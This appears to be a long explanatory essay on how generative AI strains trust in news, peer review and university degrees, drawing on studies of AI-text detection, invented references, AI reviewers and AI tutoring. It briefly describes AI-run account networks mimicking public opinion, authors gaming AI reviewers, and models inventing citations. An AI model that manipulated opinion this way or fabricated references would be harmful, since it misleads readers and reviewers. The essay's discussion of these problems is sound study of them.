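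The dividend appeared when people read about a scandal but largely vanished when they saw video of it. The false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

The exception for video may not last. It presumably existed because people believed video was hard to fake, and Schiff and colleagues published their results in February 2024, before most people had seen realistic AI video. Someone who has since seen an AI video of a Senate candidate singing in a dress might more readily believe a politician who says a real clip is fake. The remedy is also fragile, because it requires a fact-checker whom voters will believe and someone to pay for the investigation.

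### How software detects AI text

Software can pick up patterns in text that most readers miss. Developers train a detector on many passages by people and many by language models, and it learns which combinations of words are more common in each. The detector then scores a new article by how likely it is that a model wrote it, and labels the article as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written articles but misses more AI-written ones.

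Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 articles through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the articles are AI-written, the results are:

- AI-written: 1,000 articles, of which the detector flags 900 and misses 100
- Human-written: 9,000 articles, of which the detector flags 90

The detector flags 990 articles and is right about 900, or 91%. Its estimate that 9.9% of articles are AI-written is very close to the true share because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but 90 writers are wrongly accused. If only 1% of the articles had been AI-written, the same detector would have made 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so most of the accusations would have been false. A flag is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a reporter, even though the detector can be accurate enough for a survey of an industry.

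### AI text in American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, and slightly more than half of those as wholly AI-generated.

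Some members of the team work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if people believe that AI text is common and that the detector works. But when the audit tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, it flagged only five, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, only about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags on news articles would be wrong. In a sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, so Pangram's estimate of how common AI text is overall is more reliable than its label on any one article.

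Small papers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at bigger papers. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Among owners, the rate was above 15% at the chain Boone Newsmedia and below 1% at Hearst. Advance Publications used AI for 81% of its weather reports but disclosed this.

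Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Newspapers have a reason to keep quiet, since 56% of Americans say they would have less confidence in an article if they knew that an AI had written it. Newspapers that hide their use of AI usually face no consequences.

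Readers have reason to be cautious, because some articles now appear under a newspaper's name without anyone having checked them properly. The team checked 100 articles labeled as AI and 100 labeled as human, and found at least one invented claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The errors included fabricated quotes and wrong statistics. AI may not have caused the whole gap, because the articles flagged as AI came disproportionately from small papers, where fewer editors check the work.

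At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, AI text appeared mainly in opinion pieces. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 4.6% of those and 0.7% of all articles collected from the three papers' websites. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were guests, such as politicians and executives, while regular columnists hardly used AI. Even careful reporters can pass on AI text without knowing it. A California paper printed an article that Pangram classified as human-written, except for a quotation that the source had apparently generated with AI.

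Some sites look like newspapers but don't have a newspaper's staff. The audit found one, Argonaut, whose articles were all AI-generated and whose reporters seemed to be invented. Deck quotes the Philadelphia site Billy Penn, which reported in November 2026 that centraljersey.com had run stories under the names of at least three journalists who did not write them.

The volume of automated stories is itself a problem because it can make original reporting harder to find. If a town's two reporters publish ten stories a week and an automated site publishes 190, a local story picked at random has a one in twenty chance of being the reporters' work. Search engines and feeds do not pick at random, so the real odds depend on how well they identify original reporting. The audit counted what newspapers published, so it cannot show how much good work readers missed.

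### Networks of accounts and planted stories

Coordinated groups of AI-run accounts can also imitate public opinion, a danger researchers warned about in *Science* in 2026. Older fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting identical messages. A language model can give each of 1,000 accounts its own history, interests and style, and have them argue for the same conclusion in different words. The accounts can test several messages and adjust them based on how people respond. A reader who would distrust one stranger may still be impressed when many seem to agree. The warning is about what the technology makes possible, and is not evidence that such a network has changed an election.

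A related dispute concerns Russian websites that publish many false stories. NewsGuard argued that the sites published them partly so that chatbots would find and repeat them. A later study attributed the problem mostly to gaps in the available sources, because chatbots cited these sites mainly when little else covered the subject.

If planted stories had corrupted the models generally, chatbots would repeat them even on subjects that reporters had covered well, whereas if gaps in coverage are to blame, falsehoods should get through mostly on obscure questions. NPR's test, in which every chatbot rejected the false story about the shelled monastery, fits the second explanation better. That is only partly reassuring, because propagandists can deliberately look for the gaps.

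### Signing what is genuine

Provenance standards help honest people prove where their material came from. The best known is C2PA, from an industry coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Suppose a reporter photographs a contract at the town hall with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It stores the hash with the time and the type of device, and signs this record with a secret key. When the picture editor crops the photograph, the editing software records the crop, calculates a new hash and adds its own signature. A reader's software can then recalculate the hash and check who signed. If someone has changed the price on the contract since the last signature, the hashes will not match.

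A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene in a signed photograph may still be fake, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake image.

Signatures also get lost easily. Many social platforms and messaging apps compress images and discard the attached data, and a screenshot creates a new file with no history. Most cameras in use do not sign their images. Some people, such as witnesses who fear arrest, remove the record deliberately.

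A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 fakes reach readers, and 5% of the genuine ones and none of the fakes have a valid signature. Then 51% of the 1,950 unsigned pictures are fake, barely more than the 50% of all the pictures. If 90% of the genuine photographs kept their signatures, 91% of the unsigned pictures would be fake. But readers would then tend to mistake the other 100 genuine photographs, many of them from people with old phones, for fakes, and a politician caught doing something wrong in one could easily claim it was fake.

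Watermarks instead identify AI-generated content. The generator hides a pattern in an image's pixels or a text's word choices, and matching software can detect it later. Unlike attached data, the pattern can survive a screenshot. But heavy editing or rewriting may destroy it, and people who run a generator on their own computers can often turn watermarking off.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026) and Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the date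 as 2 December. The most likely explanation is that generators already on the market in August had four extra months to comply.

Publishers can often avoid labelling AI-generated text. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) lists four ways they can qualify for an exemption. The EU AI Act exempts text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor approves an AI-written article can therefore print it without a label, and readers cannot tell how carefully the editor read it.

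## Can peer review cope when papers are cheap to write?

Journals and conferences vouch for research papers much as an editor vouches for a newspaper article. Generative AI has made papers much quicker to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers' output changes when they start using it. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

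To recognise AI-assisted papers, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They assumed that an author had adopted AI from the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted, then compared the author's output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted it. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

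The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was between 24% and 46%. Many researchers in the first group write in English as a second language, so AI probably saves them more time. This is a benefit, because whether a study gets published shouldn't depend on how fluent its English is.

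### When polished prose becomes a bad sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also scored how complex each abstract was, based on the length of its sentences and words. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

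Complex writing now predicts a weaker paper, possibly because careful researchers edit the model's output, while those who leave the ornate version in place have also taken less care over the research. If AI had only made polished prose easy for everyone to produce, complexity would have stopped predicting quality at all. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge by the writing will rely more on the reputations of authors and universities. That would hurt many of the people whom AI helps most.

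The study does not show that AI caused the extra output. Researchers about to have a productive year may be more inclined to try a chatbot, and an author who posts more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. The method also misses authors who heavily edit AI text. The data end before models could reason at length or search the literature by themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to how much AI adds to output now.

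### Wider reading, narrower science

Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI led researchers to a wider range of work, although many people had feared it would send them all to the same famous papers. The team compared what people arriving at arXiv from Bing and from Google opened before and after February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. After that date, Bing users opened books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Researchers who adopted AI in their writing were also 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months younger.

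Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently contrary result in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI in the research. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so more people may have been working on the same problem without taking account of each other's results.

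The two studies measured different uses of AI. Hao and colleagues counted papers that used AI in the research method, such as a neural network that reads scans, and most of the years they covered came before chatbots. They did not count a paper just because a chemist had asked ChatGPT to tidy its abstract.

Each researcher can also read more widely while the group studies fewer topics. Suppose ten researchers each study a different disease and cite work on two diseases. Then a hospital releases a database of scans for an eleventh disease, and eight of them switch to it because they can train AI on the scans. Each may now cite work on four diseases, but the group studies only three instead of ten. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. They also found that the papers citing a typical AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a typical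 non-AI paper, even though AI papers as a whole covered a narrower range.

A narrowing of under 5% is modest, and topics with plenty of data might have attracted many researchers anyway. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with more novel and more highly cited research, though the benefits depend heavily on how researchers use AI. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because papers can each be novel and still cover similar topics.

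### What extra submissions do to screening

Suppose a conference receives 300 sound papers and 700 weak ones, and its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 15% of the weak ones. If AI then triples the number of weak papers and the reviewers are as accurate as before, the results are:

| | 700 weak papers | 2,100 weak papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers accepted | 240 | 240 |
| Weak papers accepted | 105 | 315 |
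| Total accepted | 345 | 555 |
| Share of accepted papers that are sound | 70% | 43% |

In general, with *s* sound papers, *w* weak ones, and acceptance rates of *a* and *b*,

share sound = *sa* / (*sa* + *wb*)

To get back to 70%, the reviewers would have to accept only 5% of weak papers instead of 15%, while handling 2,400 submissions instead of 1,000. If the conference had room for only 345 papers and filled it with the same mix, about 149 sound papers would get in, down from 240. The other 91 or so would be rejected because of other people's submissions.

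The example is pessimistic because it doesn't count the extra sound papers that AI helps people write. If the numbers of sound and unsound papers both tripled, 70% of accepted papers would still be sound, but the conference would need three times as many reviews. The example is also optimistic, because reviewers may judge each paper less well when they have more to read.

Submissions to some conferences have tripled. ICLR received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Some of that growth reflects the boom in AI research, and nobody knows how many of the extra papers are weak.

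### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, with plausible titles and real researchers' names. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in large databases and Google Scholar. Some genuine references can't be found this way because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the team measured the failure rate before chatbots were available and attributed only the increase above that rate to invention. This method can estimate how many references in a collection of papers are invented, but it cannot show which ones.

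By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN. In PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles, the share was 0.27%. At about 30 references per paper, the arXiv rate comes to roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated a 2025 total of 146,932 invented references across the four collections. Most affected papers contained only a few, which suggests that they come mainly from many authors who don't check all of a model's suggestions, rather than from a small group of fraudsters.

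Existing checks miss most invented references. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found the same failure in the published proceedings of four computing conferences. No papers had invented references in 2021, but 13 of 353 papers did in 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, and none of the 13 papers disclosed using it for citations.

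Software can do much of the work of checking references. The tool that Bienz and colleagues used leaves five to ten references per paper for a person to look up. Invented references may also become rarer, since they could not get a newer version of ChatGPT to make one up entirely, although it still got authors' names wrong. But an invented reference is useful evidence that the author cited something without reading it. Once models stop inventing titles, authors can still cite real papers they have not read, and reviewers will find that much harder to notice.

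Invented references also tend to credit people who are already prominent. The real researchers named in them had 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, and the genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite slightly less famous work. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues studied the least careful users, who may take whatever the model offers first.

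### Trying AI in live peer review

Conferences have begun to test whether AI can help reviewers keep up. ICLR ran a randomized trial in 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, covering more than 20,000 reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. The AI did not assess the papers themselves.

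Kim and colleagues compared two reviewing policies in a larger experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban. The researchers randomly assigned policies among the papers and reviewers where either policy was acceptable.

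The choice of policy barely affected decisions. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the process rated them very slightly higher.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% used one, and 36.5% used it in a way the policy forbade. The experiment therefore compared some AI use with a lot of it. The 69-percentage-point gap was still wide enough that a large effect on decisions would probably have shown up. But the result applies to AI as a reading and writing aid, and provides little evidence about AI judging papers.

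ICML also hid marks in the PDFs to catch reviewers who gave a paper to a language model despite having agreed not to. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. The survey suggests that many others were not caught, although the people who chose to answer it may not be typical of reviewers.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, by giving each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it critiqued its own draft before producing the final review. All the reviews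 were finished in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for spotting technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor problems and to contain technical errors of their own. Almost half of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and nearly as many said it had caught something a human would have struggled to find. Only 14% said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper.

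The pilot cannot show whether AI reviews improved decisions, because every paper received one. The survey was also voluntary. But human reviewing is easy to improve on in some respects. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had deliberately inserted. An AI review that catches some of these errors for less than a dollar is good value, provided that someone checks it.

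### Why AI reviews are a poor replacement

Reviewers who all rely on the same AI model miss the same flaws, just as readers who all ask the same chatbot pick up the same errors. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three rely on one model that has a 40% chance of spotting it, the chance stays at 40%.

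Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviews resemble one another more than other reviews do. An AI detector, which makes some mistakes, labelled 21% of 75,800 reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. These were slightly more similar to each other than the remaining reviews were. The gap was much larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in one model's reviews of about 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's actual reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

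Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. But the people making the decisions had seen the human scores, so the better prediction doesn't prove that those scores identified the best science. The human scores also had an advantage because there were more human reviews than AI ones overall, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score.

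Authors can also game AI reviewers, because changes to a paper's presentation can raise its score without improving the research. Human reviewers are vulnerable to this too, as the old advantage of complex prose suggests, but an AI reviewer reacts more predictably, so authors can learn what raises its scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that tests of AI reviewers can overstate their reliability, because authors have not yet had a chance to adapt. In their account, writing papers and generating reviews are both easy to scale up, while trustworthy evaluation is scarce.

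This counts against letting AI decide which papers to accept. It matters less when AI only lists possible errors for a human to check, because an author gains little by influencing a system that gives no score.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes verify a result, so readers do not have to trust its author. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a claim and every step of its proof as code. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed logical rules, which are the same whether the author is a famous professor, a paper mill or an AI model.

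In the screening example, this would reduce the acceptance rate for false proofs from 15% to practically zero. Accepted proofs would then remain as reliable as before even if the number of false proofs tripled. A correct proof cannot pass until someone translates it into Lean, but its author loses only time.

OpenAI used Lean for its model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it announced on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns problems such as 3-SAT, where the task is to determine whether *n* variables, each either true or false, can be given values that meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice of values takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a billion for 30 variables.

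Cleverer methods are faster, but Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that the worst cases still take exponential time. In symbols, there is some fixed number *δ* above zero such that no algorithm can always finish in fewer than about

2^(*δn*)

steps. Researchers could keep finding smaller values of *δ*, but could never get it all the way down to zero. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

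exp(*n* / √log *n*)

Here *n* is multiplied by 1/√log *n*, which falls below any fixed *δ* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

### What the computer does not check

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement its author typed in, which may not be the statement the author meant. If the code's definition of running time left out a slow step, Lean could correctly certify that an algorithm is fast by that definition when it is actually slow. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, stresses that people still have to check what the formal statement covers.

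Szeider checked the Lean statement of this result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after the announcement. He found that it expresses what OpenAI intended, but with a weaker speed guarantee than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The weaker guarantee is enough to refute the hypothesis, though readers have to rely on the ordinary written proof for the stronger one.

Lean also doesn't measure how important a result is. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so the algorithm will not speed up any real calculation. The algorithm matters because many theorems say that some other problem is hard *if* the hypothesis is true. Those theorems remain logically correct, and Lean would still accept their proofs,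 but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Only someone who knows the field can see that the new proof has made many older ones nearly worthless.

A valid proof can also leave people without an explanation. Aaronson wrote that the refutation came "even as we struggle to digest the previous courses". Mathematicians read proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and someone has to extract those ideas from a long machine-made argument.

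Most research cannot be certified this way. Lean could confirm that a formula in the sleeping-pill study follows from its assumptions, but not that the nurses recorded every fall.

### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field the refutation affects, has changed its rules for 2027. Its organisers say AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, all of which must be signed and posted publicly. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantial use. Reviewers may use it too if the authors consent.

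STOC also requires authors to send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Its *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video is meant to provide a new sign of understanding that takes effort to fake. Someone who understands the proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't may need weeks to learn the field. A video is weaker evidence than a live talk, because AI may help prepare the slides and organise the presentation, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. It may also disadvantage nervous speakers and people less comfortable in spoken English, including some whom AI had just helped with their writing. The organisers reduce that risk a little by ignoring production quality.

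STOC's organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and its public list shows 1,665. The limit of five may have prevented even more, but it doesn't restrict first-time authors who each send one paper. Committee members don't have to watch the videos, but watching a 25-minute video for every submission would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members.

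For 2027, ICLR limits most authors to 20 papers, but allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. Zhao and colleagues' results give the stricter limit some support, since authors who cited invented references had published far fewer papers than comparable authors. But most newcomers don't cite invented references, and the limit means a student with two good papers has to hold one back.

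FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). An unenforceable ban mainly punishes honest people, and disclosure has a similar weakness, as the 13 papers with invented references showed.

Another theory conference, FOCS, has not yet decided what to do. After a meeting on 9 November 2026, its organisers began asking researchers which of its traditional purposes should remain a priority for 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, in *FOCS community survey*). The options include selecting the best papers, spreading results and introducing young researchers to the field. AI has made it harder to select the best papers, but people can still meet and explain their work to each other.

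Universities face the same problem when they hire. Counting papers was already a poor way to judge ability, and it now risks rewarding carelessness. The arXiv authors who cited invented references used to publish less than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had roughly doubled their output relative to that group and caught up.

In a statement dated 30 October 2026 and carried by Planet Musings, a group of mathematicians urges mathematics departments to change how they review research and hire people. The group asks departments to adopt the recommendations they can use immediately and to start rethinking evaluation in the longer term. It accepts that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty at first. A hiring committee that gave each of 300 applicants half an hour to explain one paper would need 150 hours.

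## What does a degree certify when AI can do the coursework?

Most employers trust that a university has already checked what a graduate can do, so they don't question applicants at length about their work. A degree has two functions. Its courses teach students, and the certificate is evidence of what they learned for people who don't know them. AI can affect one function without the other. A student might learn a great deal from an AI tutor and still hand in essays that are no evidence of what she knows. Another might let AI do his homework, learn very little, and get a low mark in a strict exam that accurately reflects this.

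### An essay that takes ten hours or four

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a qualification can signal ability to employers even if its holder learned nothing while earning it, as long as less able people find it harder to earn.

Suppose a good mark requires an essay that takes a weak student ten hours and a strong student four, and each is willing to spend up to seven hours on it. Only the strong student writes the essay, so the mark distinguishes the two. If AI then reduces the work to one hour for both, they both hand in a good essay, and the mark no longer shows who is stronger.

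Suppose also that a company would pay a strong graduate $60,000 a year and a weak one $40,000. If it can't tell them apart and expects equal numbers of each, it might offer everyone $50,000. Each strong graduate then earns $10,000 less than if the company could tell them apart, and each weak one earns $10,000 more.

Coursework is practice as well as a signal, so students who give it to AI may also learn less. That loss would not arise in the pure case of Spence's signaling model, where an essay is only a signal.

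### Has the signal weakened?

In August 2026 a committee at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can give reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, proofs and programming. It found that students use AI often and that fewer of them attend office hours. It considered AI detectors quite unreliable. Many instructors told the committee that policing AI use was damaging their relationship with students, and students feared false accusations.

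It is harder to establish how much coursework students hand over to AI, because those who break the rules have a reason not to admit it. One indication comes from a trial of AI teaching tools (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). The researchers wanted to compare exam scores, but had to drop ten of 54 otherwise usable course offerings because nothing reliably stopped students from using AI in the assessments, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. Nearly a fifth of these courses were using assessments that could not show what students could do alone.

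Hiring provides more direct evidence of a signal failing. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once workers had AI, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion.

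Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with the written signals removed. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower pay more than offset the weaker hires. These figures come from a model, not from hiring records after ChatGPT.

AI should weaken degrees as a signal of ability less than it weakens cover letters. A degree combines dozens of marks, some of them from supervised exams, and shows that its holder got through admissions. Employers can also interview graduates. On Freelancer.com, a worker's reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, so employers had little besides the cover letter to judge ability by.

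### What students learn with AI

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues shows how AI can improve students' work without improving their own ability. Tech & Learning reports that nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part. After a lesson, some practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, which would give them the answers. They did 48% better on the practice questions than pupils without AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that they did worse on later exams without help. Pupils whose version of GPT-4 gave only hints avoided this harm.

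Results from several larger trials came out in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers maths classes in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low studied remedial maths in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe a trial at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The table also includes the 19-university trial.

| Trial | Students | How they used AI | What researchers measured | Effect (standard deviations) |
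|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | In pairs, during lessons their teacher led | Maths test from an outside organisation | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Pupils in 18 middle schools | Optional chat during required practice | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Optional assistant on the course website | Final course grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students | Tools that each instructor designed | Supervised exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

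Pupils used AI much more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, which may explain part of the difference between the two school trials. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goal of each lesson, put pupils in pairs with Google's Gemini and then led a class discussion. Pupils spent about 15 hours with Gemini and mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. In Tennessee, a teacher or specialist also led the sessions, but pupils decided whether to ask the AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains in Tennessee were about what the same practice website produces without AI, so Oreopoulos and Low think the gains probably came from the practice.

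Both results have caveats. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The comparison classes carried on with standard lessons, so pair work and class discussion in the Gemini classes may account for some of the gain. Stronger pupils also benefited more. By Google's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one equally far below gained about 0.06. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars but has much larger effects, of about 0.3 standard deviations.

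The Maryland result is the most alarming but the least convincing. Liu and colleagues randomly chose which instructors' students would get the assistant. Recorded participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. The main estimate of the fall in grades comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29, which is significant only at the looser 10% level.

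However, only about 15% of the students who were offered the assistant ever used it, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out. If the whole effect came through those students, their grades must have fallen by

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to nearly the bottom. That is hard to believe of a tool that 40% of users opened for only one session. With just 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could have produced much of the gap. It was also hardly a test of tutoring, since all but two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to answer questions directly.

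The 19-university trial measured learning better, because students sat the exams under supervision and without AI. Instructors built AI practice tools, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The margin of error was wide, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.59 for the larger estimate. The team sensibly dropped courses with insecure assessments, but decided to do so after the trial had begun. Instructors had also volunteered, and they measured learning with their own exams. Students most often praised the AI for practice and exam preparation, so some of the gain may be skill at answering one instructor's questions.

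Incentives probably matter as much as the design of the tool. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook passage and a reward for doing well on an exam about it. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read alone first. This seems to contradict the Turkish experiment, where restrictions helped. But these students had little to gain from copying an answer because their reward depended only on the exam, whereas in ordinary coursework a copied answer earns the same mark as an original one.

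Results also depend on what researchers count as learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports on supervised sessions in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without help, and the gain was still there a week later. AI hardly changed the quality of their essays, so a university that marked only essays would have seen almost no benefit.

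### Making marks mean something again

Universities can make degrees a better signal of students' abilities by watching students work, talking to them about it, grading the stages of a project, or allowing AI and setting harder tasks. All of these take staff time. The estimates below assume a course of 200 students and assistants who cost $40 an hour. The staff times are invented for illustration.

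| Assessment | Staff time per student | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 20 minutes of marking | $13 |
| Supervised exam | 20 minutes of marking, plus a share of four supervisors for three hours | $16 |
| Oral exam | 20 minutes of talking and 10 of notes | $20 |
| Ambitious project with AI allowed | 30 minutes of marking and a 10-minute conversation | $27 |
| Project graded in stages | Three rounds of 15-minute feedback and 20 minutes of marking | $43 |

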